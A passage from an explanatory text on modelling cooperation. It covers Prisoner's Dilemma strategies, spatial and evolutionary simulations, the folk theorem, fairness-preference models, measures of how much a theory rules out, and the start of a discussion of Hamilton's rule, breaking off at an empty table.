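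The economist Bruce Linster had all 26 compete in an evolutionary simulation in 1992. The most successful was Grim, the harsh strategy that never forgives a defection. Two of its rivals show how the list affects its chances against Tit-for-Tat. Both defect in the first round. One, a naive player, then cooperates for ever, and the other then copies its partner's last move. With Axelrod's payoffs, the average scores per round in a long game are:

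| | Against the naive player | Against the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 3 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 5 | 1 |

Tit-for-Tat goes back to cooperating with the naive player, while Grim exploits it for the rest of the game. Tit-for-Tat and the copier retaliate against each other endlessly, each scoring 5 and 0 in turn, while Grim and the copier end up in mutual defection. If the two rivals are equally common, Grim averages 3 and Tit-for-Tat 2.75. If a modeller removes the naive player, Tit-for-Tat scores higher than Grim.

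When players make mistakes, forgiving strategies can do better than harsh ones. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied all the one- and two-state strategies in a game where players take turns and sometimes make errors. Selection led to one of three outcomes. Two were uncooperative populations, one of unconditional defectors and the other of Grim players, who stop cooperating for good after the first error. The third was a cooperative mixture led by a strategy called Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates again. Unlike the Tit-for-Tat model, this one begins to explain why people forgive, because forgiving and unforgiving strategies compete in it and errors give players a reason to forgive.

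The list of 26 still excludes strategies that need a longer memory. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) put 164 strategies, including some with long memories and some they had trained for the task, through an evolutionary process. The strategies that best resisted invaders had evolved a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other. A two-state strategy could do little of this. A conclusion about which strategy evolution favours applies to a particular list of strategies, so a modeller should say how the list was made.

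### A kindness to strangers that depends on two options

A missing strategy can matter even when the model is not about the list of strategies. Volunteers in laboratories often pay to help anonymous strangers whom they will not meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) proposes that this generosity is a by-product of uncertainty. People can never be sure that an encounter is the last, and they lose more by wrongly treating a lasting partner as a stranger than by making the opposite mistake.

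The simulations followed 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly. Each agent saw an unreliable cue about which kind of pair it was in, and then chose either to play Tit-for-Tat or to defect in every round. In some simulations, evolution set how likely an agent was to cooperate when it believed the pair would meet only once. In others, evolution set how much evidence an agent needed before believing that. Agents evolved to be generous even when the evidence pointed strongly to a single encounter.

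The donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds shows why. Against a partner who plays Tit-for-Tat, a Tit-for-Tat player earns 20 if the pair meets repeatedly and 2 if it meets once. A defector earns 3 in either case. If p is the chance that the pair will meet repeatedly, Tit-for-Tat is better when

20p + 2(1 − p) > 3,

which means that p must exceed 1/18, or about 6 per cent. An agent that is 90 per cent sure it will never see its partner again should still cooperate.

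But the agents have only two options, and both of them decide the whole relationship in the first round. An agent cannot hold back at first and become friendly later. Suppose we add a cautious strategy that defects in the first round, cooperates in the next two whatever happens, and then copies its partner. Against Tit-for-Tat it gains 3, suffers one round of retaliation, and cooperates from then on:

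| Strategy | Against Tit-for-Tat, repeated meetings | Against Tit-for-Tat, one meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 20 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3 |
| Cautious | 18.3 | 3 |

The cautious strategy loses 1.7 if the pair meets repeatedly and gains 1 if it doesn't. Tit-for-Tat is now the best of the three only when p is above 37 per cent, which removes much of the generosity towards probable strangers.

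A population of cautious players also keeps the other two strategies out. When pairs meet repeatedly, cautious players earn 18 with each other, while a lone Tit-for-Tat player among them earns 17.9 and a lone defector about 5. When pairs meet only once, cautious players and defectors get nothing and a Tit-for-Tat player loses 1. Players in this population cooperate with lasting partners but never help strangers, although b, c and the length of relationships are the same as before. Specialists would expect something like this from the folk theorem, the result that repeated play can sustain a great many different outcomes. Matthew Zefferman criticised Delton and colleagues' model on related grounds in 2014, for assuming that cooperation is the best choice in a repeated game.

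Delton and colleagues explain that they used Tit-for-Tat only to represent conditional cooperation in general, and that they also tried Grim in its place. A cautious player who meets Grim never gets a second chance, and earns only about 1.3 from a relationship that would have been worth 20. So among unforgiving people, it makes sense to be generous at a first meeting even when a second is unlikely.

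So Delton and colleagues' explanation may be right, but besides uncertainty it depends on how much a cold start damages a relationship, which researchers could measure. If a new neighbour who ignores you in the first week can make up for it in the second, the model gives little reason for generosity to strangers. Delton and colleagues call such generosity the "necessary" by-product of selection under uncertainty, which is too strong because adding one strategy can remove it.

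### All at once or one at a time

Timing can matter as much as strategy. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a grid. Each cell plays with its eight neighbours and itself, then copies the highest scorer among those nine. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = S = 0, with T somewhat less than 2, so the game is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators survived in shifting clusters, even though the players had no memory and could not retaliate.

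In this model, all the cells update at the same moment. In 1993, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance had them update one at a time instead, and defectors took over.

A straight border between a large block of cooperators and a large block of defectors shows why. Let T = 1.9. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it scores 6. A cooperator one row further back scores 9. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.9 = 5.7.

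If all cells update together, the border cooperators copy the cooperators behind them, which score 9, and so keep cooperating. The border defectors score only 5.7, so they all copy the border cooperators, which score 6, and the border moves forward by a whole row.

If cells update one at a time, the first border defector to become a cooperator does so alone and scores only 4. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and score 7.6, while the best cooperator it touches scores 7, so it goes back to defecting the next time it updates. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 9.5, which beats the 9 of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators. Defection therefore spreads from corners whether cells update one at a time or all at once.

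The same arithmetic supports the reply that Nowak and May published with Sebastian Bonhoeffer in 1994. They found that cooperators could survive without simultaneous updating when the temptation to defect, T, was lower. The lone new cooperator on the border keeps cooperating if 7 > 4T, so a row can advance one cell at a time when T is below 1.75. Both sides were right, but about different values of T. The original result depended on both the neighbourhood and simultaneous updating, while at lower temptations cooperators can survive through the neighbourhood alone.

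A shared clock is reasonable for annual plants that all set seed in autumn, but less so for shopkeepers who change their prices whenever they like. A modeller who isn't sure whether a shared clock is realistic can run the model with and without one.

### Whom to copy

Which neighbour an agent copies also affects whether cooperation emerges. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) compares two rules on a square grid. Copying the best-scoring neighbour, as in Nowak and May's model, leads to cooperation. When each agent instead compares itself with one neighbour, using the imitation rule behind the replicator equation, everyone ends up defecting.

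This can happen at the border. After one defector has switched, some border cooperators score 7 and have a defecting neighbour who scores 7.6. If they copy their highest-scoring neighbour, they keep cooperating, because another neighbour is a cooperator who scores 9. If they compare themselves with one neighbour chosen at random, they will sometimes pick the defector and may switch to defecting.

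Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues, who derived the condition b/c > k for networks in 2006, compared three update rules. With b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4 neighbours each, their results for large populations and weak selection are:

| Update rule | Condition for selection to favour cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, and the neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k | Favoured, since 5 > 4 |
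| Someone reconsiders, and may copy a neighbour or stay the same | b/c > k + 2 | Not favoured, since 5 < 6 |
| Someone reproduces, and the offspring replaces a neighbour | None | Never favoured |

Under the last rule, a cooperator's help makes its neighbours more likely to reproduce, and their offspring may take the cooperator's place. The same network and payoffs therefore support opposite conclusions about whether having few neighbours promotes cooperation, depending on the rule. *Public goods games on any population structure* examines groups that contribute to a shared fund. It reports that how much the fund must multiply contributions before selection favours cooperation also depends on the network and on details of the model.

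A modeller could try to avoid choosing a copying rule by letting the rules evolve, so that agents copy a successful neighbour's rule as well as its behaviour. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the rules that favour cooperation win, the case for networks as a cause of cooperation becomes stronger, but if only the other rules survive, it is hard to argue that networks promote cooperation at all.

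*Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2010) had two kinds of agents compete on irregular networks. One kind copied their highest-scoring neighbour, and the other chose whom to copy at random, with better odds for higher scorers. The first kind displaced the second only where the population ended up cooperating, so a modeller can't assume that evolution would have supplied the rule that favours cooperation. For people, at least, experiments on networks can show which rule they use.

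### A reciprocator that cares about others

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, present an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that appears at first to have cooperation built in. It values its partner's payoff as well as its own. If B is how strongly it believes that the partner is the same kind of agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, it chooses the action that maximises

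own payoff + B × partner's payoff.

In a donation game, a reciprocator therefore helps when B × b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, it helps any partner it thinks is more than one-third likely to be a reciprocator too.

It starts with B at one half, so it helps at first. Suppose it considers the other possibilities, a selfish partner and an unconditionally generous one, equally likely at 25 per cent each, and suppose that one action in twenty goes wrong. If the partner then fails to help for no apparent reason, the probabilities of seeing this are 0.05 for a reciprocator, 0.05 for a generous partner and 0.95 for a selfish one. By Bayes' rule, B falls to

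(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.09,

and the reciprocator stops helping. If the partner had a reason to withhold help, such as an earlier refusal by the reciprocator, B falls by less.

Agents in the simulation spread according to the payoffs they actually receive, so a reciprocator that gives away 1 to a selfish partner has lost 1, however much it values the partner's gain. Selfish agents do better than reciprocators when pairs meet fewer than three times, or when about three actions in ten or more go wrong. Among agents who meet only once, selfish agents also do better when others seldom see what agents do or misread it 7.5 per cent of the time or more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocators outcompeted Tit-for-Tat and other well-known strategies over most of the range that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried.

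The model still favours the reciprocator, which begins with a list of the kinds of agent it might meet, because the simulation fills the population from the same list. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied the starting value of B and report that the results held, but adding a kind of partner that isn't on the list would be a harder test.

The selfish rival also considers only its payoff in the current round, so it never helps anyone in order to be helped later. A patient selfish agent could behave exactly like a reciprocator until near the end. If every pair played nine rounds of the donation game, two reciprocators would earn 18 each, and an agent that cooperated with a reciprocator for eight rounds and then defected would earn 19. The well-known strategies in the comparison react to recent moves and do not count rounds, so none of them can wait until the last round to defect.

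Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no agent can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without becoming one. That is true of an agent that must keep behaving well forever. The source code is public, so a further simulation could settle whether it also holds for an agent that knows when the relationship will end.

### Networks that cooperated before anyone knew why

The physicist Alexander Feigel was evolving populations of small neural networks that played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they always became cooperative. His colleague Alexandre Morozov told Nautilus, in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?*, that Feigel "had no idea why". The two then looked for a simpler model that would produce the same effect.

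There are no grounds for saying that the payoffs were tuned to get cooperation. Morozov gives them as T = 20, R = 10, P = 0 and S = −10, which is a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10. But cooperation can be unexpected and still be built into the rules. Riolo and colleagues' agents were also free to evolve, though a rule in the program forced them to help their twins. When cooperation appears unexpectedly in a simulation, the first thing to look for is something the agents cannot do, such as refuse to help a twin.

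Morozov and Feigel (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, conclude that cooperation emerges because agents treat different opponents differently. In older models, each agent has one probability of cooperating, whoever the opponent is, and according to Morozov such a population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. In the new model, an agent can cooperate with one group and defect against another. Morozov and Feigel say that they need no assumptions about kinship, population structure or explicit reciprocity, only that agents recognise opponents consistently over several encounters.

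Comparing the model with the older ones is a good test, because it removes the proposed cause and cooperation disappears. The model also passes the test that Riolo and colleagues' model failed, since agents can refuse to cooperate with their own kind. Morozov says that when a group is popular with everyone else and spreads quickly, the population becomes cooperative if the group's members like each other, but eventually collapses if they don't. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026), a press release from the Hebrew University, shows both outcomes, with one simulated population reaching almost complete cooperation and another sinking into selfishness.

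Recognition is a demanding requirement, however. Suppose a population is a single group whose members all cooperate with each other and earn 10 per encounter. A mutant appears that looks exactly like the others but never cooperates. It earns 20 per encounter and spreads if the others judge it by its looks, but it may earn nothing if they can tell it apart some other way and respond differently. Cooperation is therefore safe only if a change in behaviour comes with a change that others can notice, or if others learn from what the mutant did last time.

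If the networks learn from past encounters, the mechanism is close to reciprocity. A Rutgers press release describes them as playing repeated games, and quotes Morozov's advice to "remember who you interacted with and react in the same way". If they rely on appearance, the mechanism is close to the tags in Riolo and colleagues' model. Morozov told Nautilus that agents who disguise themselves, or add noise to the features others recognise, are a subject for future research. That would be the most useful next test, given how a little noise in the tags affected the earlier model.

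## Ask how many outcomes the model could have fitted

In the shovelling example, a researcher could match any observed share of shovellers by adjusting T, so the match was no reason to believe the model.

Psychologists have had the same trouble with their theories. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argue that besides seeing a good fit, readers need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely those results were to begin with. Suppose a model allows only cooperation rates between 35 and 45 per cent. An observed rate of 40 per cent supports the model if the margin of error is 3 points, but if the margin is 30 points, the true rate could easily lie outside the model's range. And if every earlier experiment of this kind had found a rate in that range, anyone could have guessed the result without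 the model. Roberts and Pashler could find no case where a theory supported mainly by good fits had led to demonstrable progress.

A model's freedom to fit different outcomes is easy to spot when the modeller picks a payoff to match the data, but harder to spot when the payoffs stay fixed and the model has many equilibria, or when the modeller infers people's preferences from the behaviour those preferences are supposed to explain.

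### Almost any level of cooperation can be an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by being the only one to switch. The folk theorem concerns how many of these equilibria a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has when there is no known last round. It got its name because game theorists commonly knew it before anyone published it. John Nash had noticed one case by the early 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out in comments on a draft of Flood's report that the unforgiving strategy Grim is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end.

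The proof starts with any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than mutual defection does. Both players follow the pattern, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. A player who departs gains once and then loses a little in every later cycle, so they end up worse off if the game is likely to last long enough. The threat of permanent defection is believable because when both players always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

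With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, suppose the pattern is that both cooperate in one round out of six. A player who defects in a cooperative round gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. After that they lose 2 in every sixth round, when they would have had 3 and now get 1. If w is the chance of another round, the game reaches the next cooperative round with probability w⁶ and the one after that with probability w¹², so the expected loss is

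2(w⁶ + w¹² + ...) = 2w⁶/(1 − w⁶).

This is at least 2 when w⁶ is at least one half, which means that w must be at least 0.89. Similar sums for other patterns give:

| Pattern | Average payoffs | Cooperation rate | Smallest w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 100% | 0.50 |
| One always cooperates, the other every second round | 1.5 and 4 | 75% | 0.84 |
| Both cooperate every second round | 2 and 2 | 50% | 0.71 |
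| Both cooperate one round in six | 1.3 and 1.3 | 17% | 0.89 |
| Nobody cooperates | 1 and 1 | 0% | Any |

At w = 0.9, all five patterns are equilibria, including one in which a player accepts much less than the partner gets. A researcher who finds a cooperation rate of 50 per cent could correctly report that it is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but could have said the same of 17 or 75 per cent.

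In the 1990s, the economist Ken Binmore used the folk theorem against Axelrod. Game theorists had known for decades that the threat of retaliation could sustain cooperation, so Binmore did not regard that part of Axelrod's message as a discovery. The open question was which of the many equilibria a population would reach, and he thought Axelrod's tournaments gave no good reason to single out Tit-for-Tat. Northcott and Alexandrova add that someone who drops Tit-for-Tat and relies on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma alone is worse off, because they cannot explain why players reached one equilibrium instead of another.

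Models of repeated play still imply that cooperation will fail if the chance of another round is low enough. Without some further argument, though, they don't predict how much people will cooperate when that chance is high.

### Which equilibria could evolution reach?

Biologists and economists have tried to supply that further argument. One proposal is that human groups settle at different equilibria and the more cooperative groups outcompete the rest. Another relies on rare mutants meeting each other, which can favour full cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, accepts that both processes are possible but thinks they need very particular conditions. The first requires competing groups with different norms, and the second is weak because rare mutants seldom meet.

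André proposes asking which equilibria a population could reach by small steps. Many equilibria in the folk theorem are circular, meaning that a behaviour is worthwhile only because everyone else already has it. If everybody else cooperates only on odd days, it is best to do the same. But the ability to tell odd days from even ones is no use to the first individual that has it.

To make this precise, André starts with a population that behaves in the same way in two situations, and considers a mutant that behaves differently in each. The mutant strategy can evolve only if, against the existing population, it earns more than

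- the existing strategy,
- a simpler mutant that always does what the new strategy does in the first situation,
- a simpler mutant that always does what the new strategy does in the second.

Suppose everyone always cooperates, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. A mutant that cooperates on odd days and defects on even days averages 4, while the cooperators usually get 3. But a mutant that always defects gets 5 and is simpler, because it doesn't have to track the day. André assumes that simpler mutations appear sooner, so the unconditional defector would spread first. If everyone always defects instead, a mutant that cooperates on odd days gets 0 on those days, when the others get 1, and fails at once.

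Tit-for-Tat fails in that second population too, as it did in the earlier models of repeated meetings. By André's definition, a population that starts at an equilibrium stays there, so one that starts with unconditional defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting unconditionally. André concludes that reciprocity can evolve only where individuals already have some immediate interest in cooperating, and therefore cannot evolve in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

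This leaves far fewer possible outcomes and makes the theory easier to refute. Finding a species in which reciprocity had evolved from unconditional defection under Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would be good evidence against it. But some of this precision comes from added assumptions that could be wrong. The prediction depends on the ancestral strategy, which the modeller has to choose. The three comparisons also count only encounters between a mutant and the existing population. In the earlier model that combined kinship with repeated meetings, Tit-for-Tat could spread from very small numbers because its first users sometimes met each other.

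The argument also applies better to genes than to agreements between people. Two neighbours who share a parking space can agree in one conversation that one will use it on odd days and the other on even days, without first trying a simpler arrangement. A modeller who wants to explain a human custom would need another way to narrow down the equilibria, such as evidence about which arrangements people think of first.

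### Preferences that the choice itself reveals

Suppose Ann and Ben play for money, and the amounts are £5, £3, £1 and £0. Ann knows that Ben has already cooperated. She could take £5 and leave him nothing, but she cooperates, so each gets £3.

Many economists would say that Ann was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the revealed-preference approach, preferring one option to another means choosing it when both are available. Ann's choice shows that she ranks the outcome with £3 each above the one with £5 for herself, so for her R is greater than T, and her payoffs don't form a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the pound amounts do. On this view, a player who knows what the other has done cannot cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating would show that it was a different game.

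Binmore takes this approach, and it is consistent. It also corrects the common mistake of treating money as everything a player cares about. But it cannot explain why Ann cooperated. If she had taken the £5, we would have inferred by the same reasoning that T was greater than R, so no choice of hers could have counted against it.

Northcott and Alexandrova set out the defence that an explanation of this kind sounds like a tautology but implies claims about what people would have done in other circumstances. For example, an economist might say that two firms keep their prices high because they expect to go on dealing with each other. This implies that they would have cut prices in a single encounter, which could be false.

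They reply that the approach excludes fear, trust and other states of mind, which explain much of what people do. They add that it must still get the behaviour right, and they argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma fails to do so even in its most famous applications.

A revealed preference can become testable once someone uses it to predict a different choice. Suppose Ann prefers £3 each to £5 for herself and nothing for Ben, and in another test prefers £5 for herself and nothing for Ben to £4 for herself and £1 for Ben. If her preferences are consistent, she must also choose £3 each over the £4 and £1, and an experimenter can check by offering her that choice. The test works only if her ranking of two outcomes stays the same whatever else is on offer. If a theorist lets preferences change freely with the list of options, utility maximisation fits any data, which is why *How Flexible is that Functional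 Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) calls it vacuous.

### A taste for fairness, with numbers to fit

A more informative approach is to say what else people care about and how much. *Direct Tests* describes how economists developed models of social preferences in response to data from games in which fairness matters. The best known is the one that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. In the version for two players,

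utility = own payoff − α × (how far the partner is ahead) − β × (how far the player is ahead).

At most one of the two differences applies in any outcome. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is between 0 and 1.

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets a utility of R = 3 by cooperating, because neither is ahead. If she defects she gets T but is ahead by T − S, so her utility is 5 − 5β. She does at least as well by cooperating if

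β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) = 2/5 = 0.4.

If Ben defects, Ann does best to defect too, because cooperating would leave her with nothing, 5 behind him. So for anyone with β above 0.4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in money but a Stag Hunt in utility.

Suppose an experiment finds that 15 per cent of people in Ann's position, who know their partner has cooperated, cooperate in return. A researcher can fit this result by assuming that 15 per cent of people have a β of at least 0.4. The researcher could have fitted a result of 80 per cent just as well, so the fit is no evidence that a dislike of being ahead motivates the cooperators.

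The model is less flexible when both players choose at the same time, because Ann's expectations then matter. If α and β are both 0.6 and she thinks Ben will cooperate with probability p, her expected utility is 6p − 3 from cooperating and p + 1 from defecting, so she should cooperate only if p is at least 0.8. This threshold varies with α and β, but within Fehr and Schmidt's limits it is always above two thirds. If players' expectations are correct, the model can therefore fit only a cooperation rate of zero or a rate above two thirds. To fit a rate of 40 per cent, a researcher would have to assume that some players were too optimistic, and that assumption would be one more thing to adjust unless someone had asked the players what they expected.

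### The argument over whether Fehr and Schmidt had predicted anything

Fehr and Schmidt knew that the model needed fixed numbers. They proposed a distribution of α and β based on the ultimatum game, in which one person offers a share of a sum to another, who can accept it or leave both with nothing. They then used this distribution for other games. In the table, the offers and the replies to cooperation follow from their equations:

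| Share of people | α | β | Offer in the ultimatum game | Returns cooperation when payoffs are 5, 3, 1, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | One third | No |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Four ninths | No |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | One half | Yes |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | One half | Yes |

In 2010, in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, Binmore and Avner Shaked accused Fehr and Schmidt of presenting fits as predictions. They said Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the parameters with other results in view and had used different ones in later papers. Fehr and Schmidt answered in *On inequity aversion* that the criticism was unfounded. Their aim had been to see whether one simple model could account for fair behaviour in some games and selfish behaviour in others.

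The equations support some of the criticism. Given the values of α in the table, anyone with a β between about 0.24 and 0.5 makes the same ultimatum offer, four ninths, so the offers can't show whether the second group's β is 0.25 or 0.45. The model predicts that 40 per cent of people return cooperation at our payoffs if that β is 0.25, and 70 per cent if it is 0.45. If a researcher picks between those two values after seeing how many people cooperate, the result is a fit, even though the distribution came from another game. It is a prediction if the researcher keeps 0.25 because it is already in print.

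Northcott and Alexandrova report that Binmore and Shaked also argued that the great majority of laboratory subjects end up defecting in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas once they have had time to learn. This may not count against a theory in which people have a lasting taste for fairness, because someone with a β of 0.6 stops cooperating after meeting enough defectors to no longer expect cooperation. To test whether subjects have instead learned to make more money, an experimenter could let experienced players see that their partner has cooperated before they choose. Players who dislike being ahead should still cooperate, while those who have learned to make money should defect.

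Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran a more direct test in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). They had the same people play four games, and used two of them, an ultimatum game and a modified dictator game, to measure each person's α and β. In the dictator game, one person alone decides how two people are paid. If that person is indifferent between getting 20 while the other gets nothing and both getting 12, then 20 − 20β = 12, so β is 0.4. They then used the measured values to predict what each person would do in the other two games, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and a public goods game.

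The model predicted the group's overall behaviour with some success, but predicted individuals' behaviour less well. The second finding matters more for explanation. Suppose 40 people in a hundred have a β above 0.4 and 40 return cooperation. The totals match, but if the two sets are mostly different people, a dislike of being ahead does not explain why most of the cooperators cooperated. Earlier researchers who compared one group's ultimatum offers with another group's cooperation could not have detected this mismatch.

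### Measuring how much a model explains and how much it rules out

So far we have worked out by hand what each model could have fitted. Economists have developed two measures that a computer can calculate for more complicated models. They have mostly used these measures on choices between gambles and on other games, but the measures apply equally well to models of cooperation.

The first, completeness, is about accuracy. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, start from the fact that nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly, so a model's error has to be compared with the smallest error anyone could achieve using the same information. They define

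completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − smallest achievable error).

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. They estimate the smallest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts that people will respond to each question as other people did on average. They fit both the model and the table to nine tenths of the data, test them on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every tenth.

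One of their data sets contains 8,906 answers from 179 people, who said how much money for certain they would consider as good as a given gamble. The baseline is the gamble's average payout. Expected utility theory allows for the possibility that an extra pound matters less to people who already have more, and prospect theory also allows people to give too much or too little weight to probabilities:

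| | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's error of 67.38 comes from differences between people who faced the same gamble, so no theory that uses only the prizes and probabilities could do much better.

A model's completeness depends on which questions the experimenters ask. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a model of how people play an unfamiliar game, in which some players think further ahead than others. It was 68 per cent complete for one set of games and 97 per cent for another, where one action was much better than the rest against an opponent who chose at random. The best model of how people make up random sequences of coin flips was only 24 per cent complete.

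A score of 95 per cent does not show whether prospect theory is right or merely flexible, as its authors acknowledged. The second measure, restrictiveness, deals with that. In the version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* published in 2026, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang have a computer invent a large number of data sets, subject only to basic constraints such as people preferring more money to less. They fit the model to each one and calculate

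restrictiveness = model's average error on the invented data / baseline's average error on the same data.

A model that fits every invented data set perfectly scores 0. A model that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

It matters that the measure reflects how close a theory comes to the results it excludes. Suppose two theories predict cooperation rates in short and long games. The first predicts only that the rate is higher in long games. The second divides the possible pairs of rates into a fine chessboard and allows only the pairs on black squares. Each theory permits half of all possible pairs, but every pair is close to one that the chessboard theory permits, so that theory rules out very little. In Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's version of this example, the first theory has a restrictiveness of about 0.30 and the chessboard theory about 0.02.

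Fehr and Schmidt's model gives another example, in which restrictiveness changes although the utility function stays the same. Suppose the invented data are a single cooperation rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the baseline always predicts 50 per cent. If players know that their partner has cooperated, and the researcher can choose how many people have a high β, the model fits every rate and its restrictiveness is 0. If both players choose at once and their expectations are correct, the model cannot produce rates between zero and two thirds. Its average squared error is then 2/81, compared with 1/12 for the baseline, so its restrictiveness is 0.30.

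Prospect theory was very flexible. In the 2020 draft, which averaged the errors slightly differently, its restrictiveness was 0.29, and it was on average 71 per cent complete even on invented data. The 95 per cent on real data is higher, so the theory does capture something, but much of its success comes from being able to fit almost anything. A rival theory, disappointment aversion, was more restrictive but only 27 per cent complete, so it ruled out much of what people really do.

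These results also show why counting free parameters, as Akaike's formula does, isn't enough. Prospect theory has only three in this application. In the 2026 version, two models of play in unfamiliar games were almost equally restrictive, although one had twice as many parameters as the other. The count leaves out how far each parameter can move the predictions, and in which direction. The parameter that bends prospect theory's weighting of probabilities improved the theory's fit to real data a lot for the flexibility it added, while some other parameters added flexibility but barely improved the fit.

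Restrictiveness depends on which invented data the researcher chooses to include. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang varied this choice slightly in their 2020 draft, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Models of repeated play were also difficult to measure, because one set of parameters can produce many equilibria. In *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, Fudenberg, Gao and You have since extended the measure to models with more than one equilibrium.

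Both measures score a theory at whichever parameter values fit best, but researchers usually have some idea of the right values before they collect new data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, treats those values as part of the theory, drawing parameters at random from the range that earlier studies support and testing the predictions without fitting. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility theory kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion kept 3 per cent, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting. The test of prospect theory was not fully independent, because the 166 papers behind its parameter values included the study that supplied the data, but one paper among so many had little influence.

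Researchers could test Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution in the same way. With money payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it implies that 40 per cent of people will return cooperation when they know that their partner has cooperated. If both players choose at the same time and have correct expectations, it implies that nobody will cooperate.

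## Tell a testable rule from an identity: the dispute over Hamilton's rule

The most flexible formula fits every possible set of data. Hamilton's rule, the condition rb > c from the harbour model, can be either such a formula or a testable claim. It is a prediction if a researcher measures b, c and r before checking whether a gene for helping spreads, but it can't fail if the researcher calculates b and c from the same data that show whether the gene spread.

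The two versions look the same when written down, which has caused a long dispute. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". More than a hundred biologists replied that the theory built on it is as general as natural selection itself.

### How to derive a rule that cannot fail

Suppose each individual either carries a certain gene (p = 1) or doesn't (p = 0), and has w offspring of its own type. (In this section w is fitness, not the chance of another round.) The carriers' share in the next generation is the number of offspring that carriers have, divided by the number that everyone has. Subtracting the carriers' present share gives

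change in share = Cov(w, p) / average w.

The covariance, Cov(w, p), is the average of w × p minus the product of their averages. It is positive if carriers have more offspring than others and negative if they have fewer. This is a simple case of an equation that George Price published in 1970. It holds whatever the reason for the difference in offspring, so it doesn't explain that difference.

Now give each individual a partner, and let q be the partner's type. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, set out the remaining steps. We fit the equation

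w = a − cp + bq + e,

where a, b and c are the same for everyone and e is each individual's leftover. The usual method, least squares, picks the a, b and c that make the sum of the squared leftovers as small as possible. It always produces leftovers that are uncorrelated with p, so taking the covariance of both sides with p gives

Cov(w, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(q, p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p. If we define r as Cov(q, p)/Var(p), this becomes

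Cov(w, p) = Var(p)(rb − c).

With two types, this r is the same measure of assortment as before. Var(p) is positive whenever both types are present, so the carriers' share rises exactly when rb > c. We did not assume that anyone helps anyone else, or even that the fitted equation closely matches the data.

### The right direction for the wrong reason

In *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013), Allen, Nowak and Wilson invented several traits to show how misleading the fitted b and c can be. In one example, jealous individuals seek out and attack partners who have many offspring. An attack cuts the victim's offspring from 5 to 4 and the attacker's from 1 to 0.

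Suppose ten birds live in pairs. Two of the pairs consist of a jealous bird and its victim, and none of the other six birds is jealous:

| | Own type p | Partner's type q | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
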